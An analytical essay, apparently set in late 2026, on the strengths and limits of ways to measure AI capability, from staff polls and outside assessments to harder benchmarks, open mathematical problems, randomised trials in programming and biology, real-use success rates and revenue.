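Researchers who use a model every day know a lot about where it fails, and the survey asked them about exactly the ability in question, so it may well have been better evidence of that ability than another coding benchmark. But Anthropic's employees have an interest in the release, and 16 opinions are much weaker evidence than 16 independent tests. If the staff all use the model in the same way, they may all miss the same ability.

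People are also poor at estimating how much AI helps them. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these polls very weak evidence. People had put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR estimated that the company had sped up only about twofold.

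An outside assessor with access to a company's records can provide better evidence than a poll. METR saw scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff. But in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them by saying the details could help other companies go faster.

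### The case for harder tests

Epoch's benchmarking staff are much more optimistic. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that the only obsolete benchmarks are those whose problems are text-only, easy to grade, and solvable by experts in a few hours, and that dropping any one of these features leaves plenty of room for harder tests. For example, the Epoch team labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave AI systems the instructions, and asked in which step each part first appeared. The best models scored about 40%, although people could probably do the task in well under half an hour.

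Another approach is to find a kind of task whose difficulty has no obvious limit. In MirrorCode, which Epoch developed with METR, an AI system has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It gets the documentation and a working copy that it can run any number of times. The programs can range from about ten lines of code to tens of millions.

Tom Adamczewski, who built most of MirrorCode, said on the podcast that AI had already rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines. It hadn't completed the hardest tasks, which involve around 100,000 lines, on a budget of up to about a billion tokens. His best guess was that it would complete those too with a larger one. He had expected the benchmark to be very hard, but models saturated many of the early tasks before it came out.

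His experience confirms the METR staff member's point that models can overtake a test while it is being built, but MirrorCode still had harder programs left. MirrorCode also avoids the cost of paying people to attempt each task, but as a result nobody knows how long the tasks would take a person. Adamczewski's estimate of several weeks for the 16,000-line program is, as he says, extremely speculative. A failure on MirrorCode can therefore put an upper bound on the size of program that a system can rebuild with a given budget, but not on the system's time horizon.

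The longer tasks that METR added in November 2026 may also have raised the ceiling of its test suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that is right, the new suite can measure models that the old one could not. But the extra range depends on estimated human times, which are less reliable than measured ones. The title of METR's own post, by Kinniment and colleagues, still describes the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure".

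### The supply of expert judgement

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that the shortage is of people who can write good questions. They model how well a single question separates the best systems as

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

- θ is the difficulty of the question.
- c is the ability of the best systems.
- z, between 0 and 1, is how far the question has leaked or developers have tuned their systems to it.
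- φ is a function that is largest when θ equals c.

A question is most useful when its difficulty matches the ability of the best systems, because a question they all pass or all fail can't separate them. As c rises, the easy questions lose their value first. A question with z at 0.5 is half as useful as a fresh one of the same difficulty.

Esposito and Zhang then assume that harder questions need better experts, and that the cost of a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty. They support this with pay data for more than 1,000 professionals on micro1, a platform that hires experts to train and evaluate AI. On average, they earned 15% to 25% more per hour there than in their main jobs. The quarter of them with the most difficult tasks and scarcest credentials earned 35% to 50% more.

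The data show that expert judgement costs more when the work is hard, but they give little evidence that it is running out. A company that can afford a top lawyer can usually afford to pay 50% more. The figures also come from one platform and cover general training and evaluation work, so they don't show what a benchmark question costs or how that cost changes as models improve.

Esposito and Zhang's argument about incentives is stronger. Whoever pays for a good test gets only part of the benefit, because customers, regulators and rival companies can all use the results. So companies tend to spend too little on tests, and those that do pay have a reason to choose questions that suit their own models. Esposito and Zhang recommend public funding, independent control, and publishing how the test works while keeping the questions in current use secret.

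The model also assumes that the difficulty of a question depends on the quality of the expert who wrote it. This assumption doesn't hold where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Adamczewski can test whether an AI system has rebuilt a compiler without being able to rebuild it himself. Some expert judgement is still necessary. Burnham personally reviews every problem in Epoch's collection of unsolved mathematics, and says that the main bottleneck is having ideas for suitable problems.

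### Open problems

An unsolved problem can test a system beyond the level of any human expert. If nobody has found the answer, it can't be in the training data. Epoch's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* contains problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, but for which a program can check a proposed solution.

People first have to establish that the problem is unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, explained that he marked a problem as "open" if he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. This was good evidence that the model could search the literature, but not that it could do new mathematics.

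*FrontierMath Erdős* tests AI on a fixed list of 68 Erdős problems with a fixed budget. AI solved two of them, or about 3%. Because the list was fixed in advance, readers can see the failures as well as the successes.

The 66 failures don't give a clear upper bound on mathematical ability. Some of the problems may be beyond any method that people or machines will have for decades, and others might have been solved with a larger budget. The test also becomes less useful as people publish solutions, because later models may learn them in training. A fair comparison therefore has to give several models the same problems at the same time.

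In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

A reader can be almost certain that the Lean proofs establish their formal statements. Someone still has to check that each formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, because a mistake in a definition can turn a hard theorem into a trivial one. Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the result is new or interesting.

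Experts still have to review the rest, which is slow. If a specialist needed 20 hours to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take more than seven years of full-time work. An unchecked manuscript is only weak evidence that the model can prove the theorem in its title.

Formal checking helps most with proofs too long to read. If the checking program accepts such a proof, a mathematician needs to examine only the statement, the definitions and any assumptions, which are far shorter. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz writes that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He says Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

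Neither the 722 manuscripts nor a single famous proof gives a success rate, because OpenAI chose which results to publish and outsiders can't run the model on their own problems. A large collection of correct new proofs would be very strong evidence of ability, since luck doesn't produce them. But a success rate of 2 out of 68 is more useful for predicting what will happen with the next problem.

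### Controlled trials

A controlled trial measures what difference an AI system makes to people, rather than measuring the system itself as a benchmark does. Researchers randomly assign people or tasks to a group with AI or a group without it, and compare the results. They assign at random because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't.

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) measured how AI affected the time 16 experienced programmers took to complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

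No benchmark score would have revealed that gap, and the gap is also the best reason to be sceptical of staff surveys. But the trial tested a particular combination of people, projects and tools, so the same tools might help a newcomer who doesn't know the code.

METR reported in February 2026 that it had trouble repeating the trial with newer tools. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason.

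A trial can miss a large benefit if programmers hold back some of their tasks. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a programmer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other five. If all ten take equally long without AI, it saves 25% of the total time. If the programmer keeps the first five out of the trial, the trial will show no saving.

METR's new data suggested that AI cut task time by 18% for programmers from the original trial, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For new recruits, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. METR thought the missing tasks probably made these figures underestimate the time saved. The programmers' reluctance is some evidence that they valued the tools, though the first trial showed that people can value a tool that slows them down.

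In biology, a trial can directly test whether AI helps people do something dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. They attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

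These percentages amount to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the trial couldn't reliably detect even a large effect on completion. If AI had doubled the true completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial this size would have had roughly a one-in-four chance of a statistically significant result. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers pooled the data and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is reasonable evidence against a dramatic effect in the summer of 2025, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

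### Results about models that no longer lead

By the time the biology results appeared in early 2026, developers had replaced the models that the novices used. A time horizon on software tasks that doubles every four months grows 16-fold in 16 months. Models' skill in biology may not have improved at that rate, but nobody can assume that it did not improve at all.

A trial that finds a model helps novices stays informative longer than one that finds no benefit. A more capable successor will probably help novices too, unless its developer has made it refuse, but it may also help where the earlier model did not. A slow trial is therefore much better at showing that a danger exists than at showing that current models are safe.

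Developers could shorten the delay by preparing the laboratory, the tasks and the volunteers before a model is ready. They would still have to wait for the experiments, because cells don't grow faster when AI progress speeds up.

### Evidence from real use

Companies can also watch what happens when people use AI at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its coding agents completed real research tasks on their own in March and October 2026. Success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

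These figures suggest a horizon of roughly two to four hours in this work, compared with about a working week for GPT-6 Astra on METR's new tasks. Real tasks are often vaguer, and OpenAI estimated both their length and whether the agent succeeded, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a gap of more than tenfold further supports Naam's argument that METR's hours shouldn't be read as hours of ordinary work.

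The average success rate can also change when the mix of tasks changes. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If staff gave the agents equal numbers of each, the overall rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to four-fifths of the tasks, the rate would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents.

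Effects further downstream of an AI system are even harder to interpret. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes their work.

The smaller rise in releases doesn't prove that the extra code was bad. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, while planning, review and testing take the rest. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, a release takes 77% as long, so a team can produce 30% more releases. The same figures could result if programmers wrote a lot of code that nobody needed. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to track how much of the code people kept and used.

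Downloads also depend on people outside the team. Users have limited attention, and 30% more apps won't give them 30% more time to try new ones. Flat downloads therefore limit how much benefit we can claim has reached users so far, but they are weak evidence about what the systems can do.

### Revenue and adoption

Revenue has an advantage over every test in this section because customers pay with their own money, and many stop paying if the product is useless to them. It also covers a huge range of work that no benchmark includes. But revenue depends partly on prices and advertising, so it can change while the system stays the same.

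At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. Staff may have learned to run more agents at once or received larger budgets, so the increase doesn't measure how much more capable the agents became.

Adoption can also keep growing after progress stops. Burnham thinks that if AI had stalled at the level of GPT-4, businesses would still have taken a long time to find all its uses. Their spending would have risen throughout, and a revenue chart would have looked like steady progress.

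High test scores can also come with smaller economic effects than people expected. Adamczewski said that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer half the questions on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, he would have predicted much larger economic effects than followed. Burnham replied that people had expected the test to show more than it could. That is plausible, and another possible explanation is that firms are slow to reorganise their work. A hospital may take years to approve a system that could read its scans today, and during those years it will spend nothing on it.
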